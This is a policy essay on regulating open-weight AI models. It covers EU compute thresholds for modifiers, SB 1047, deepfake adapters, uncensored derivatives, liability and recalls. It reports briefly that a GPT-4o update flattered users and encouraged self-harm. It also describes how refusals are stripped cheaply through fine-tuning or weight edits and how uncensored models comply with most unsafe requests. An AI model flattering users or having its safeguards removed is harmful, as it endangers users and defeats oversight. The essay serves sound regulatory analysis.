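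Few developers have followed OpenAI's example in public. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025, each from a different organisation. Six developers reported curating their training data for safety, but two of them covered it in three sentences or fewer, and only one gave it a section of its own. Only OpenAI reported testing deliberately modified versions of its model, gpt-oss, and none of the ten reported training their models to resist tampering. Some developers may have done this work without publishing it, but a regulator cannot base an exemption on work it hasn't seen.

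### Closed models that customers can fine-tune

Supporters of open models can object that closed models share this weakness. Several companies let customers fine-tune closed models, and Qi and colleagues used one such service to weaken GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards for less than $0.20. *The Open Weight Paradox* concludes that restrictions on publishing weights address only part of the problem. A law that required durable safeguards from open models but ignored fine-tuning services would be inconsistent.

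The usual reply is that the operator of a closed service keeps control of the modified model. The operator can check the training data, refuse a suspicious job, watch how the customer uses the result and close the account. Data checks aren't enough by themselves, since Hossain and colleagues cite research in which harmful data got past them. But the modified model stays on the operator's servers, so the operator can still remove it after discovering a problem.

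In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss, because users keep the copies they download. The larger version of gpt-oss was being downloaded over three million times a month when Casper and colleagues checked.

The reply is convincing only if the operator uses its powers. A company that never looks at its customers' fine-tuned models has only a theoretical advantage over an open developer. Regulators should test closed models after fine-tuning too, and ask the operator how quickly it detected and stopped testers who posed as customers and misused the service. An open developer has no equivalent power after release, so testing before release matters more.

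### What a rule-maker should measure

Testers should first measure what a modified copy can do. Suppose model A refuses 95% of harmful requests as shipped and model B refuses 60%. Testers then spend $1,000 trying to make each as dangerous as possible. Afterwards, A completes 70% of a set of dangerous tasks and B completes 35%. The best open model already available completes 40% after the same treatment. A does better on refusals, but releasing it would raise the share of these tasks that people can complete with an open model by 30 percentage points. Releasing B wouldn't raise it at all.

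To make such a comparison reliable, a rule could set these conditions for the test:

1. Testers examine the weights without outside filters and have permission to modify them. They should be independent of the developer, given how often outsiders have defeated defences that looked strong to their inventors.

2. They report cost in money, computing time, data and expertise, and test at more than one budget. A number of training steps means little by itself.

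3. They measure general ability alongside harmful answers, so that a broken model doesn't count as a dangerous one.

4. They count refusals separately from wrong answers. In three of Reflection's biology tests, for example, a refusal counts as a mistake, so a model that refuses could score below its real ability.

5. They repeat the dangerous tasks with relevant documents and search tools available, especially if the developer relies on filtered training data.

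6. They measure refusals again after ordinary, harmless fine-tuning. This is the figure that matters most to hospitals and other downstream modifiers.

Cost figures would also help authorities apply existing law. The EU's new ban on systems that generate intimate images without consent depends partly on whether a system can do so without "significant technical modification". A change that costs 20 cents and needs little expertise hardly seems significant, while one that needs a specialist team and weeks of computing probably is.

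This testing could burden the small developers that an exemption is supposed to help. Hossain and colleagues tried nine kinds of tampering with 40 settings each, which takes 360 runs for a single model. A university shouldn't have to pay for that before publishing a small translation model. Regulators can avoid most of the cost by first checking whether a copy without refusals could help with anything dangerous, because the tampering tests are unnecessary if it couldn't.

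## Following duties through modified copies

People can turn one open model into thousands of modified versions, and the law has to decide who, if anyone, has a provider's duties for each. The EU gives those duties to whoever modified the model, but only if the modification took a very large amount of computing power. California's legislature passed a bill that would have kept the original developer responsible for most modified versions, but the governor vetoed it.

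### How derivatives multiply

*Spanner* (2026), a paper on tracing models' ancestry, reports that Hugging Face hosted 3,265,679 models on 23 November 2026, including 441,895 labelled as text generators. Constellation Research, quoting a Hugging Face report from August 2026, gives 151,448 derivatives for Alibaba's Qwen models and 82,506 for Google's. People added 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day in the first seven months of the year. Alibaba puts the Qwen total at more than 300,000 (Fortune, 2026), perhaps because it includes derivatives on other sites or those whose makers didn't name the parent model.

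Much of this activity is routine. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, for which Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg mapped 1.86 million models, describes the family of IBM's Granite 3.1. The original had 18 direct children, five of them fine-tuned versions and 13 compressed copies. Only two of the fine-tuned versions had descendants, but these brought the family to 147 models over five generations. The longest chains on the site run to nearly 40 generations, but Longpre and colleagues found that only 7% of downloads go to models two or more steps from the original.

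A regulator that wants duties to carry over from a model to its modified copies has to know each copy's parent, the model it was made from. On Hugging Face, the uploader declares the parent or leaves the field empty. *modelDNA* (2026) cites an earlier finding that more than 60% of models on the site have no documented parent. Some of these are original models, but nobody can tell which ones from their pages.

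Investigators can also compare models' weights. At least ten papers since 2024 describe traces of ancestry that survive fine-tuning, merging or compression, according to *modelDNA*. Tools that detect these traces could help an authority that already suspects someone, but a false match could lead the authority to accuse an innocent developer of copying.

### Licences and documentation down the family tree

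People who modify a model usually have to follow the original's licence terms, yet many derivatives carry a different licence. Laufer and colleagues compared the licences in 320,065 pairs of parent and derivative models and found that the licence changed in 15% of them, mostly from restrictive terms to permissive ones. For example, Google's Gemma licence required anyone who passed on a modified model to include Google's terms, which banned sexually explicit uses. Uploaders who replaced that licence most often chose Apache 2.0 or MIT, which contain no such ban.

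Longpre and colleagues report a seemingly opposite trend, in which licences with acceptable-use policies are displacing open ones, as measured by downloads. Both findings can be true, because original developers can adopt stricter terms while the people who modify their models drop those terms.

An uploader can't cancel Google's rights by putting a new licence label on a derivative. A model marked Apache 2.0 may still be subject to a restriction from two generations back, so anyone judging whether a derivative qualifies for the EU exemption has to check the licences of the models it descends from too.

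Derivatives also tend to have less documentation. Where both a parent model and its derivative had a model card, the parent's was about twice as long on average, and about 30% of derivatives had cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". A short card is fine for a compressed copy if it links to the parent's, but it is a problem for a fine-tuned model whose behaviour has changed, because the parent's card doesn't describe the new behaviour.

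### Deepfake generators

The best evidence on harmful derivatives of image models comes from *Deepfakes on Demand*, by the Oxford researchers Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025). They first searched Civitai, a site for sharing image models, for everything tagged "Celebrity" and found 34,439 models made to depict identifiable people. Users downloaded these models 14.9 million times between November 2022 and December 2024. Some of the people depicted were hardly celebrities, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

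They then took 15,349 of the more popular variants of two open image generators, Stable Diffusion and Flux, from Civitai and Hugging Face and labelled each by hand from its name and description. Deepfake models made up 7.3% of the Stable Diffusion variants and 29% of the Flux variants. About 96% of the deepfake models depicted women. Nearly all were on Civitai, with fewer than 200 on Hugging Face.

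The shares probably overstate how common deepfake models are among all derivatives, because on Civitai the researchers examined only the type of file most often used for deepfakes. They also generated no images, for ethical reasons, so they could not confirm what each model produced. Many uploaders hinted at a sexual purpose, and 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models carried the tag "sexy", but a deepfake model is not necessarily pornographic. The counts stop in 2024, so they don't reflect later changes on either site.

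Most of these files are adapters, small sets of extra weights that a user loads on top of the unchanged original model. According to online guides that Hawkins and colleagues collected, making one takes as few as 20 photographs and about 15 minutes on a good home graphics card.

### Uncensored language models

People also publish "uncensored" language models, which have been modified to remove their trained refusals. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), Sokhansanj searched Hugging Face for words such as "uncensored" and found 8,608 repositories by September 2025. The search terms included "roleplay", so the total may include some models made for harmless fiction. Sokhansanj also tested 20 of the modified models and five unmodified ones on 50 unsafe requests. On average, the unmodified models complied with 19.2% of the requests and the modified ones with 80.0%.

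10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) covers January 2024 to March 2026 and lists 3,471 original uncensored models separately from 8,164 compressed copies. An AI model sorted the repositories and nobody checked its work by hand, so the counts are approximate. Lin and colleagues identified about 11,000 uncensored models by a different method in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025).

The people who remove safeguards and the people who spread the results are mostly different. 10a Labs found that only 24% of the makers of these modified models also repackage models, and that three accounts produced 52% of all compressed copies. One maker published 192 originals, from which others made about 1,800 copies that would stay online even if the maker deleted the originals.

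People can have innocent reasons for removing a model's refusals. Lee and colleagues found that users of r/LocalLLaMA wanted to avoid what they saw as overly prescriptive censorship, and a crime novelist might want the same. Of 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use uncensored models, 10a Labs classed a quarter as explicitly malicious, such as tools for fraud or writing malware. The rest could be used for good or bad purposes.

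Uncensored models are a small share of all models. Sokhansanj's 8,608 repositories were about 0.4% of the models then on Hugging Face. Together they had 43.1 million recorded downloads, while one ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million. Even among text generators alone, the originals and copies counted by 10a Labs were less than 3% of the November 2026 total. A law that put heavy duties on every modifier would mostly burden people who compress files or adapt models to ordinary work.

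### The one-third rule

The AI Act does not specify when a modifier becomes a provider, so the European Commission set a test in its July 2025 guidelines. A downstream modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats using more than a third of the original model's training compute as a sign of a significant change.

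A modifier who crosses that threshold has duties only for the change. The documentation must cover the modification, and the copyright policy and training summary must cover the new data. If the original was a systemic-risk model, the modified version counts as one too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and meet the safety duties for that class.

The arithmetic is simple for ordinary language models. By the rule of six operations per weight per token, which the guidelines also use, a model with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens takes

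6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

A third of that is 2.1 × 10^24. Fine-tuning all the weights doesn't change how many there are, so the modifier exceeds the threshold only by training on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer, or more than 5 trillion for this model. The table applies the same rule to some changes to this model, using the chip speed and rental price assumed in earlier sections.

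| Change to the 70-billion-weight model | Training compute | Share of the threshold | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression without further training | None | 0 | Negligible |
| Fine-tuning on 10 million tokens | 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP | 1/500,000 | $6 |
| Further training on 100 billion tokens | 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP | 2% | $58,000 |
| Further training on 5 trillion tokens | 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP | 100% | $2.9 million |

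Ten million tokens is plenty to change how a model behaves. The emergent misalignment experiment needed only 6,000 examples. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* cites a team that removed most of the safety training from a model with 70 billion weights for less than $200. At the prices in the table, $200 buys about 1.4 × 10^20 operations, roughly 1/15,000 of the amount that would make someone a provider. Some people edit the weights directly without any training, so their compute on this measure is zero.

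### When nobody knows the original's compute

If a modifier cannot find out or estimate how much compute the original model took to train, the guidelines replace the one-third figure with a fixed threshold. The threshold is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP (a third of 10^25) for a systemic-risk model and about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP (a third of 10^23) for any other general-purpose model.

Suppose someone makes a deepfake adapter for an image generator whose training compute is unknown. On a graphics card that performs 10^14 operations a second, 15 minutes of training takes 9 × 10^16 operations. That is about 1/370,000 of the lower fallback threshold, far too little to make the person a provider. The EU's new ban on systems that make intimate images without consent may still apply, because it covers AI systems regardless of who provides the underlying model.

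The fallback threshold can burden useful work. Suppose a university in Tallinn trains the 70-billion-weight model on another 100 billion tokens to improve its Estonian. This takes 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP, only 2% of the ordinary threshold. But if the original developer never disclosed the number of training tokens and the university can't estimate it, the fallback threshold applies, and the university exceeds it and becomes a provider. The exemption can contribute to this outcome because an exempt developer doesn't have to record its training compute.

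When someone merges two models by combining their weights, the guidelines require the compute used to make both to count towards the merged model's total for the systemic-risk test. Two models of 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP each would add up to 1.26 × 10^25, above the 10^25 threshold, although merging them takes almost no computation. Most merges combine versions of the same original model, and the guidelines don't address whether to count that original twice, which would make little sense. They also leave unclear whether the second model's training counts as part of the modification. If it does, the person who merged the models could become a provider.

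### Duties that disappear

If a modification falls below the one-third threshold, whoever made it usually does not become the provider of the modified model. The original provider still has duties for its own model, but the Commission treats later development as part of that model only if the provider does the work or has someone else do it on its behalf.

The original provider of a systemic-risk model still has some responsibility for what others do with it. The Commission justifies the one-third rule partly by arguing that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such large modifications will change the risk. That implies that the provider can reasonably foresee the effects of smaller ones, including cheap attempts to remove refusals, and should consider them in its risk assessment before publishing the weights.

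An exempt open model has had no such assessment, because providers of less capable models aren't required to do one. If someone strips its safeguards with $200 of fine-tuning, neither the developer nor the modifier has any duty under the model rules to test or document the new version. A modifier who crossed the one-third threshold could publish the result under Apache 2.0 and claim the same exemption, and would then have to provide only the copyright policy and the training summary for the new data.

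The exemption can also leave closed models without technical documentation. Suppose a firm lightly fine-tunes an exempt model and sells access to the result without publishing its weights. The original developer didn't have to document the model because its weights were public, and the firm doesn't have to because it isn't a provider of the model. The firm's customers then use a closed model with no documentation, even though the exemption was granted because people could inspect the weights. The firm may have separate duties for the product it sells, but those don't replace the missing documentation.

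Commercial firms already take part in this trade. Venice.ai, which sells access to AI models, commissioned an uncensored version of a Mistral model with 24 billion weights, and 10a Labs found 73 repackaged copies of it. Venice knew what it was ordering and could afford to document it. Yet such fine-tuning would almost certainly use far less than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

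### Whether removing safeguards is a significant change

A regulator could try to close this gap without new legislation by reading the rule to put less weight on compute, which is only an "indicative criterion". The test also includes systemic risk, and removing the refusals from a very capable model may make it much more dangerous without making it any more capable. On this reading, whoever removes them becomes the provider, however little compute they use.

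The wording allows this, but the European Commission's other statements count against it. In its *General FAQ*, it explains that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original model's compute. The guidelines also allow exceptions to a similar threshold. A model below 10^23 FLOP can count as a general-purpose model if it is capable enough, and one above it can fall outside the definition. The one-third rule has no such exceptions, although the FAQ repeats that every case needs its own assessment.

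Another objection is that the Commission doesn't let a provider escape the systemic-risk class by pointing to its safeguards, because it considers that the model still poses the risk. If adding safeguards doesn't remove a model's systemic risk, it is harder to argue that taking them away creates a new one. A supporter of the broader reading could answer that safeguards still reduce the risk, which is why the Act requires them, and that a large enough increase in risk is a significant change.

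Even if the broader reading were adopted, it would cover few of the models that people uncensor. The Act defines systemic risk as specific to the most capable models. 10a Labs found that 41% of the uncensored models and copies it identified had between 3 and 8 billion weights, far too small for that class. Under the Act, these models pose no systemic risk, so removing their refusals can't significantly change that risk.

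The reading would also produce strange results for the few models it covered. A hobbyist who uncensored a systemic-risk model over a weekend would have to notify the Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents. Most hobbyists would ignore these duties, and many publish under pseudonyms. The Commission might reasonably apply the reading to a company that sells an uncensored version of a leading model, but a drafter who wants such changes covered should write that into the law.

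### Why the Commission spares small modifiers

The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet its criterion. It calls the rule "primarily forward-looking", expects more modifiers to become providers as they use more compute, and says its approach may change.

It sets the threshold so high mainly to encourage innovation, by letting most developers build on existing models without excessive regulation. The number of derivatives supports this choice. If every modifier became a provider, the Qwen family alone would create about 200 new sets of obligations a day, mostly for changes too minor to need reporting to an authority.

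The Commission chose a relative threshold to treat large and small models alike. Fine-tuning on the same data takes more compute for a larger model, so a threshold set at a fixed number of operations would apply to modifiers of large models after less training data. The Commission also expects a modification above the threshold to involve a significant amount of data, which is worth covering in a copyright policy and a training summary.

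These are good reasons for a rule about documentation and copyright, since a person who fine-tunes on 10 million tokens has little new data to describe. They are weaker reasons for a rule about safety, because the amount of data is a poor indicator of how dangerous the change is. The Commission uses the same measure for both purposes.

### California's alternative

California's Senate Bill 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, took the opposite approach to small modifications. It initially covered models whose training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. It required their developers to take reasonable care to prevent the model and its derivatives from causing or materially enabling "critical harms". These included mass casualties from biological or chemical weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused at least $500 million of damage.

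Under California's bill, someone who fine-tuned a covered model became a developer only if they used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, the bottom of the bill's range, that is 30% of the original training compute, close to the Commission's threshold of one third. For smaller changes, the bill extended the original developer's duty of care to the modified version, whereas under the Commission's rule nobody becomes the modified version's provider.

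Developers and researchers who favoured open models objected strongly. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued in August 2024 that no developer can predict every use of a model, and that holding the original developer liable for other people's misuse would discourage open releases. Critics also feared a requirement that developers be able to shut models down, since developers can't shut down copies that other people have downloaded.

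The final text addressed some of these objections. The shutdown duty applied only to models and derivatives that the developer controlled. The bill required reasonable care rather than a guarantee, and it excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere.

The central objection remained because no known safeguard reliably survives determined fine-tuning. A developer whose model could help cause mass casualties might therefore have been able to show reasonable care only by keeping the weights private. Open developers saw this as a threat to their work, though keeping the weights of such a dangerous model private was also much of the bill's purpose.

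Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He wrote in his veto message that by focusing on the largest and most expensive models, the bill could give the public a false sense of security, while smaller specialised models might prove equally dangerous. He also criticised it for ignoring whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data. He did not discuss the bill's treatment of derivatives in the message, so the veto is poor evidence that keeping the original developer responsible is unworkable.

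Newsom's point about small models fits the evidence on harmful derivatives. Training a model with 8 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7.2 × 10^23 operations, less than a hundredth of SB 1047's threshold. Models of about that size are among those people most often uncensor, and the bill would not have covered them.

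## Finding who can be held responsible when no one controls the model

The third reason for exempting open models relies on a principle most people accept, that a duty makes sense only for someone who can perform it. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot repair or recall the copies, or monitor how people use them. Supporters therefore conclude that open developers should not have duties to do these things.

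That conclusion is right, but it covers less than supporters often want. The EU exemption for general-purpose models lifts the duties to keep technical documentation, inform downstream firms and appoint a representative in the EU, and loss of control doesn't justify lifting any of them. A developer that no longer controls the weights still knows how it trained the model, so it can document the model and inform downstream firms. It can also appoint a representative, however many copies are in circulation.

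### Control before and after release

Before release, the developer of an open model has as much control over it as the developer of a closed one. It chooses the training data, tests the model, and can delay or cancel publication. After release, it can still take down its own upload, post a warning, publish a corrected version and answer an authority's questions, but it can't make anyone install the correction. A law can fairly require the warning and the corrected version, but it would be unfair to fine the developer because a stranger kept the old file.

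Critics can answer that the developer chose to give up control. The law doesn't usually excuse people for an inability they brought on themselves. For example, a driver who has been drinking can't use slow reactions as a defense. But publishing weights is legal, and the lawmakers who exempt open models want to encourage it, so they can hardly treat it as a fault.

The criticism does support more care before release. Open developers lose control of a model once they publish it, so they have only one chance to get the release right. That is a better reason to require tests before publication than to waive them.

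### What each actor can do

Several other people and firms handle a model between its release and any harm. The table lists what each can do.

| Actor | Before harm | After harm |
|---|---|---|
| Original developer | Choose the data, test the model, decide whether to publish | Warn users and publish a corrected version |
| Downstream modifier | Decide which behaviour to add or remove, and whether to share the result | Delete its own upload, though not other people's copies |
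| Hosting platform | Set rules for uploads and check popular files | Remove the file, ban the uploader, pass on what it knows to the police |
| Company running the model for others | Filter requests and outputs, check who its customers are | Search its logs, block a customer, switch the model off |
| Firm building a product | Choose and test the model, limit what the product does | Repair or withdraw the product, compensate people |
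| User | Decide what to ask for | Delete the result and stop |

A company that runs an open model for paying customers has nearly all the control that a closed developer has. That matters most for the largest models, which most customers rent. Someone controls most of the services built on an open model, even though nobody controls every copy. The exception is a person who runs a small model at home, where no company sees the request or the result.

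### Following one deepfake through the chain

Sexual deepfakes show how responsibility can pass along this chain or fall on no one. Suppose a company publishes an image generator. A pseudonymous uploader makes an adapter that helps the generator produce convincing nudes and posts it on a model-sharing site. Someone else builds a website that uses both. A man pays the website a few euros to turn a photo of a colleague into a nude picture, then shares the picture online.

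The ban on such systems in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, has applied since 2 December 2026.

The website is the easiest case, because its operator offers a system intended for making banned images. The operator can face a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, depending on which maximum applies, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. Victims can complain to the authorities or go to court.

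So far the ban seems not to have deterred the operators. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) cites research, commissioned by Green members of the European Parliament, which found that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still online on the day the ban took effect. The ten sites had drawn more than 38 million visits in October, over six million of them from the EU. The one site that appeared to have gone offline was governed by Estonian law.

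One day is too short to judge a ban, but the Estonian case suggests that it's hard to hold a site's operator responsible if the authorities can't identify the operator or reach it abroad. Lack of control isn't the obstacle here, because every one of these sites has an operator who could switch it off in a minute.

National authorities will have to do most of this work. The Digital Omnibus gives the Commission's AI Office sole charge of a system built on a general-purpose model mainly when the same company or group made both. An independent website doesn't fit that description. In *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, written for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 高 (2026) reported that only eight member states had told the Commission by March 2026 which authority would be their contact point.

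The man is probably outside the AI Act altogether. The ban also covers using a system to make such images, but only by a "deployer", and the Act's definition of that word leaves out personal, non-professional use. He therefore has to be dealt with under criminal law. A 2024 directive on violence against women requires member states to criminalise making sexually explicit deepfakes and sharing them publicly without consent, if this is likely to cause serious harm, but they have until June 2027 to do so.

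An adapter does nothing until someone loads it into a generator, so it may not count as an AI system. The Act's product rules apply to supply in the course of a commercial activity, which may exclude an unpaid hobbyist who uploads an adapter. Even if the ban applies, an authority would first have to identify the person behind the uploader's pseudonym.

Euronews (2026) reported in May that the provisional agreement made developers of large models directly responsible if people used their systems to make these images. The adopted text is narrower because it exempts the developer of a general-purpose generator that has reasonable safeguards or that needs a "significant technical modification" to make such images.

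The law's recitals list safeguards that a provider might use. Some, such as cleaning the training data and training the model to refuse, happen before release, and their effects stay in the weights at first. Others, such as filtering prompts and detecting abuse, need someone to run the service. Under the recitals, providers who keep "effective control", for instance through a website, should also follow up misuse, with allowance made for open-source releases. This approach holds open developers to the work they can do before release and excuses them from what they can't do afterward, which is a sensible way to handle loss of control.

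A developer who posts bare weights can argue that the ban doesn't apply because the release was a model and not a system, although the recitals mention open-source releases, which suggests that lawmakers meant to include at least some of them. It is also unclear whether adding an adapter, which takes only minutes to make and less time to load, counts as a significant modification. If it doesn't, the developer has to guard against it. The Commission's draft guidelines on the ban, open for comment until 8 January 2027, could settle the point.

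Lawmakers acted after an outcry over nude images from Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, according to Khaleej Times' *European Union strikes deal to ban sexualised AI deepfakes*. Grok's operator had full control of the service and could change it for every user at once. A ban written with that case in mind fits a website better than a model released as a file.

### What platforms can be asked to do

On the day the ban took effect, the European Commission used the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they prevent the spread of nudification apps. The Commission says people often find these apps through app stores and search engines. Developers don't share weights on any of the four, so the site that hosts the adapter in the example would not have received a request.

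Under the Digital Services Act, a hosting site isn't liable for illegal files it doesn't know about. Once it learns of one, it must act quickly or lose that protection. Member states can't make it monitor everything people upload. These rules suit model-sharing sites fairly well, because a site with more than three million models can't test each one but can review complaints, such as one about an adapter named after an actress.

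A platform can also go further than the law requires. Civitai, which hosted most of the deepfake models that Hawkins and colleagues counted, banned models of real people in May 2025 under pressure from payment companies. The ban made these models harder to find on Civitai, but users then moved thousands of them to Hugging Face. Platforms could block exact copies by comparing files, but a small change to the weights defeats the comparison.

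*The Open Weight Paradox* proposes making platforms liable for hosting models on computers that can't prove they are following the rules. That might work one day, but as the paper acknowledges, older chips without this ability will remain in use for years. Until then, it is more realistic to require platforms to respond to complaints, keep records of uploaders and block known files.

### What an injured person can claim

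Fines go to the state, so the colleague in the photo needs a separate claim for compensation. The revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026 (EU Monitor, *Directive 2024/2853*, 2024), may give her one. She wouldn't have to prove fault, and under the directive's recitals (reproduced by Lexaris), an AI system's provider counts as its manufacturer.

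The directive covers death, physical injury, damage to property or data, and psychological harm that a doctor would recognise. If the picture causes the woman depression that a doctor diagnoses, she might win a claim against the website. If it humiliates her at work and she loses a promotion as a result, she would have to rely on other national laws, such as those protecting privacy and a person's image.

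Her chances against the other actors depend mostly on whether they were acting commercially, because the directive exempts free software supplied outside a commercial activity. An unpaid uploader would normally be exempt, but a company that publishes weights to attract cloud customers might not be. IAPP (2024), the privacy professionals' association, notes that supplying software in exchange for personal data can also count as commercial.

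A company can therefore be exempt from documentation requirements under the AI Act and still be liable for a defective model. This is reasonable because it spares the company paperwork without leaving other people to bear the losses its mistakes cause.

Such a company would probably have two defences. It could argue that weights are only information, because the directive's recitals exclude information and "the mere source code of software". That argument looks weak, because the weights determine the program's output when it runs, but no court has ruled on it. The company could also argue that its model was safe until someone changed it. Under the directive, a business that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, then supplies it, is treated as its manufacturer. The original firm isn't liable for a defect that others introduced later.

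The directive lets a court order a company to disclose evidence, but only evidence it has. The documentation exemption can therefore hurt the victim. A developer that never recorded its safety tests has no test records to hand over, which makes it harder for the victim to prove that the defect was there from the start.

In September 2022 the Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to help with claims that fall outside the first directive and require the victim to prove fault. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that the defendant's fault caused what the AI did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

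The proposal would have done little for people harmed by exempt models anyway. To benefit from the presumption, a victim would generally have had to show that the defendant had broken a duty meant to prevent that kind of harm. A defendant can't break a duty it is exempt from, so an exemption from regulation can also weaken a victim's claim for compensation.

### Free components and their stewards

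The AI Act puts the main burden on whoever sells the finished product. Article 25(4) therefore exempts suppliers of free components, other than general-purpose models, from the written agreements it requires of other suppliers. Recital 89 only encourages these exempt suppliers to document their work, for example with model cards. A hospital that buys a diagnostic tool deals with the tool's maker, which chose the components and charges for the tool, while a volunteer who wrote one of those components has no contract with anyone.

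Article 25(2) covers cases where a firm turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one and so becomes its new provider. Since the 2026 amendment, the original provider must tell the new one about known failures and give it technical access for testing. But the original provider can avoid both duties by stating clearly that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. A single sentence on a download page could be enough, so a new provider can easily end up responsible for a system without the knowledge it needs to meet that responsibility.

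The Cyber Resilience Act places full duties on manufacturers and none on volunteers. It also defines a category between them, the "open-source software steward", which is an organisation that supports free software intended for commercial use. OSADL's *What are “Open Source Stewards” in the scope of the CRA?* notes that neither an individual nor a manufacturer can be a steward. The Eclipse Foundation, which itself supports open-source projects, gives foundations, non-profits and some companies as examples in *Understanding Open Source Stewards and the Cyber Resilience Act* (Rybczynska, 2025).

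A steward's duties suit an organisation that maintains software without selling it. According to Springlex's *Article 24 Obligations of open-source software stewards* (2024), a steward must write a security policy, encourage developers to handle and report weaknesses, and document this in a form others can verify. It must also cooperate with authorities and, to the extent that it takes part in development, report weaknesses that attackers are exploiting. It doesn't have to certify the product, and authorities can't fine it for breaking these rules. Some of the Act's provisions have applied since September 2026 and the rest follow in December 2027, according to BCLP's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act’s obligations* (2026).

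None of these duties requires control over other people's copies. A non-profit like Ai2 could write a safety policy, name a contact person and publish warnings about serious faults. The category was not designed for AI models, and it carries no fines, which would be too lenient for Alibaba or Meta. But it shows that lawmakers can impose some duties on an unpaid publisher without treating it as a manufacturer.

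### Foreign providers without a representative

An exempt foreign provider does not need to appoint an EU representative. For other foreign providers, the representative checks that the technical documentation exists, keeps a copy for ten years, and responds to the AI Office. If it believes the provider is breaking the law, it must resign and tell the AI Office why.

The Commission can still act against a provider that has no representative. Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models* that the Commission's powers apply wherever a company has its headquarters, and that it can fine a provider just for refusing an information request. But the fine may be hard to collect. Alibaba has a reason to pay because it wants to keep selling cloud services to European businesses, while a small laboratory with no European office or customers could ignore the Commission.

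The exemption may also hurt victims. When a manufacturer is outside the EU, the Product Liability Directive allows claims against its importer or authorised representative. A representative appointed under the AI Act might not count, although the directive defines the term broadly. If such a representative does count, the exemption removes both a postal address and a possible defendant inside the EU.

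The exemption is fair for a student in Nairobi who has published one small model, because the cost of a representative might have prevented the release. That reason doesn't apply to a foreign company with paying customers in Europe.

### The first information requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office expected providers to have their documentation ready and a representative in place. Providers of systemic-risk models had to answer extra questions. Mätzler's firm sells representation to AI companies, so it benefits if they take these duties seriously, but it also sees the requests first-hand.

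More than 30 providers received a letter from Brussels under the AI Act. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a post on the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web, describes two sets of questions, one about the safety of the most advanced models and the other about copyright and transparency. The second set went especially to providers that had skipped voluntary talks with the AI Office or had not published a training summary.

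Nobody has confirmed that a company known mainly for open models was among those that had to answer. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, did not tell Euractiv which companies they were. The Chinese site 虎嗅网 names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but says the Commission published no full list. OpenAI and Google release some open models, but the concern was about their most advanced systems.

At least one of the others is probably an open developer. There are few large closed developers, and open developers still have to publish a training summary, so they could easily have received the questions about copyright. If any did, the requests would be an early test of whether the Commission can get answers from a provider that has no representative in the EU.

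### Recalling published weights

Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and fine the provider for refusing. Withdrawal means the provider stops offering the model. For AI systems, the Act defines a recall as an attempt to get them back, take them out of service or disable them. The Act has no separate definition for models. A provider can do none of these things to a model file on someone else's computer.

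A withdrawal would still remove the official download and stop the automated downloads that depend on it. Careful companies would stop using the model once they read the warning. Most people would use a very large model through cloud companies, so a few decisions by those companies could end most of its use in Europe. But the withdrawal order binds only the provider, so authorities would need other powers against a cloud company that kept offering the model. The Digital Omnibus lets the AI Office use the ordinary tools of product safety law, but only for the AI systems it supervises.

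The result would also depend on why the Commission wanted the model withdrawn. If a medical model sometimes recommended ten times the correct dose, hospitals would install a corrected version as soon as they heard about the fault. If a model helped people break into computer networks, law-abiding users would delete their copies, but criminals would keep theirs because they want that ability.

Recall therefore works fairly well for defects but badly for dangerous abilities, and a regulator who plans to rely on it for the latter misunderstands the kind of product it is regulating.

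### Why unpaid authors should not insure everyone

Supporters of the exemption have a good argument against holding the original author responsible. The man who ordered the deepfake is still answerable under criminal law, and the website that sold it is answerable under the AI Act. Both decided to do something wrong, while the author of a general image generator may have decided only to share it.

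Liability without fault also depends on the manufacturer having paying customers. Suppose a defect injures one user in a million and the average claim is €200,000. A company with a million customers can cover the claim by charging each one 20 cents more. A volunteer whose free model has a million users would owe the same amount but couldn't recover it from them. Few people would publish a free model if they faced that liability, and an insurer would struggle to price a policy for a model whose users nobody can count.

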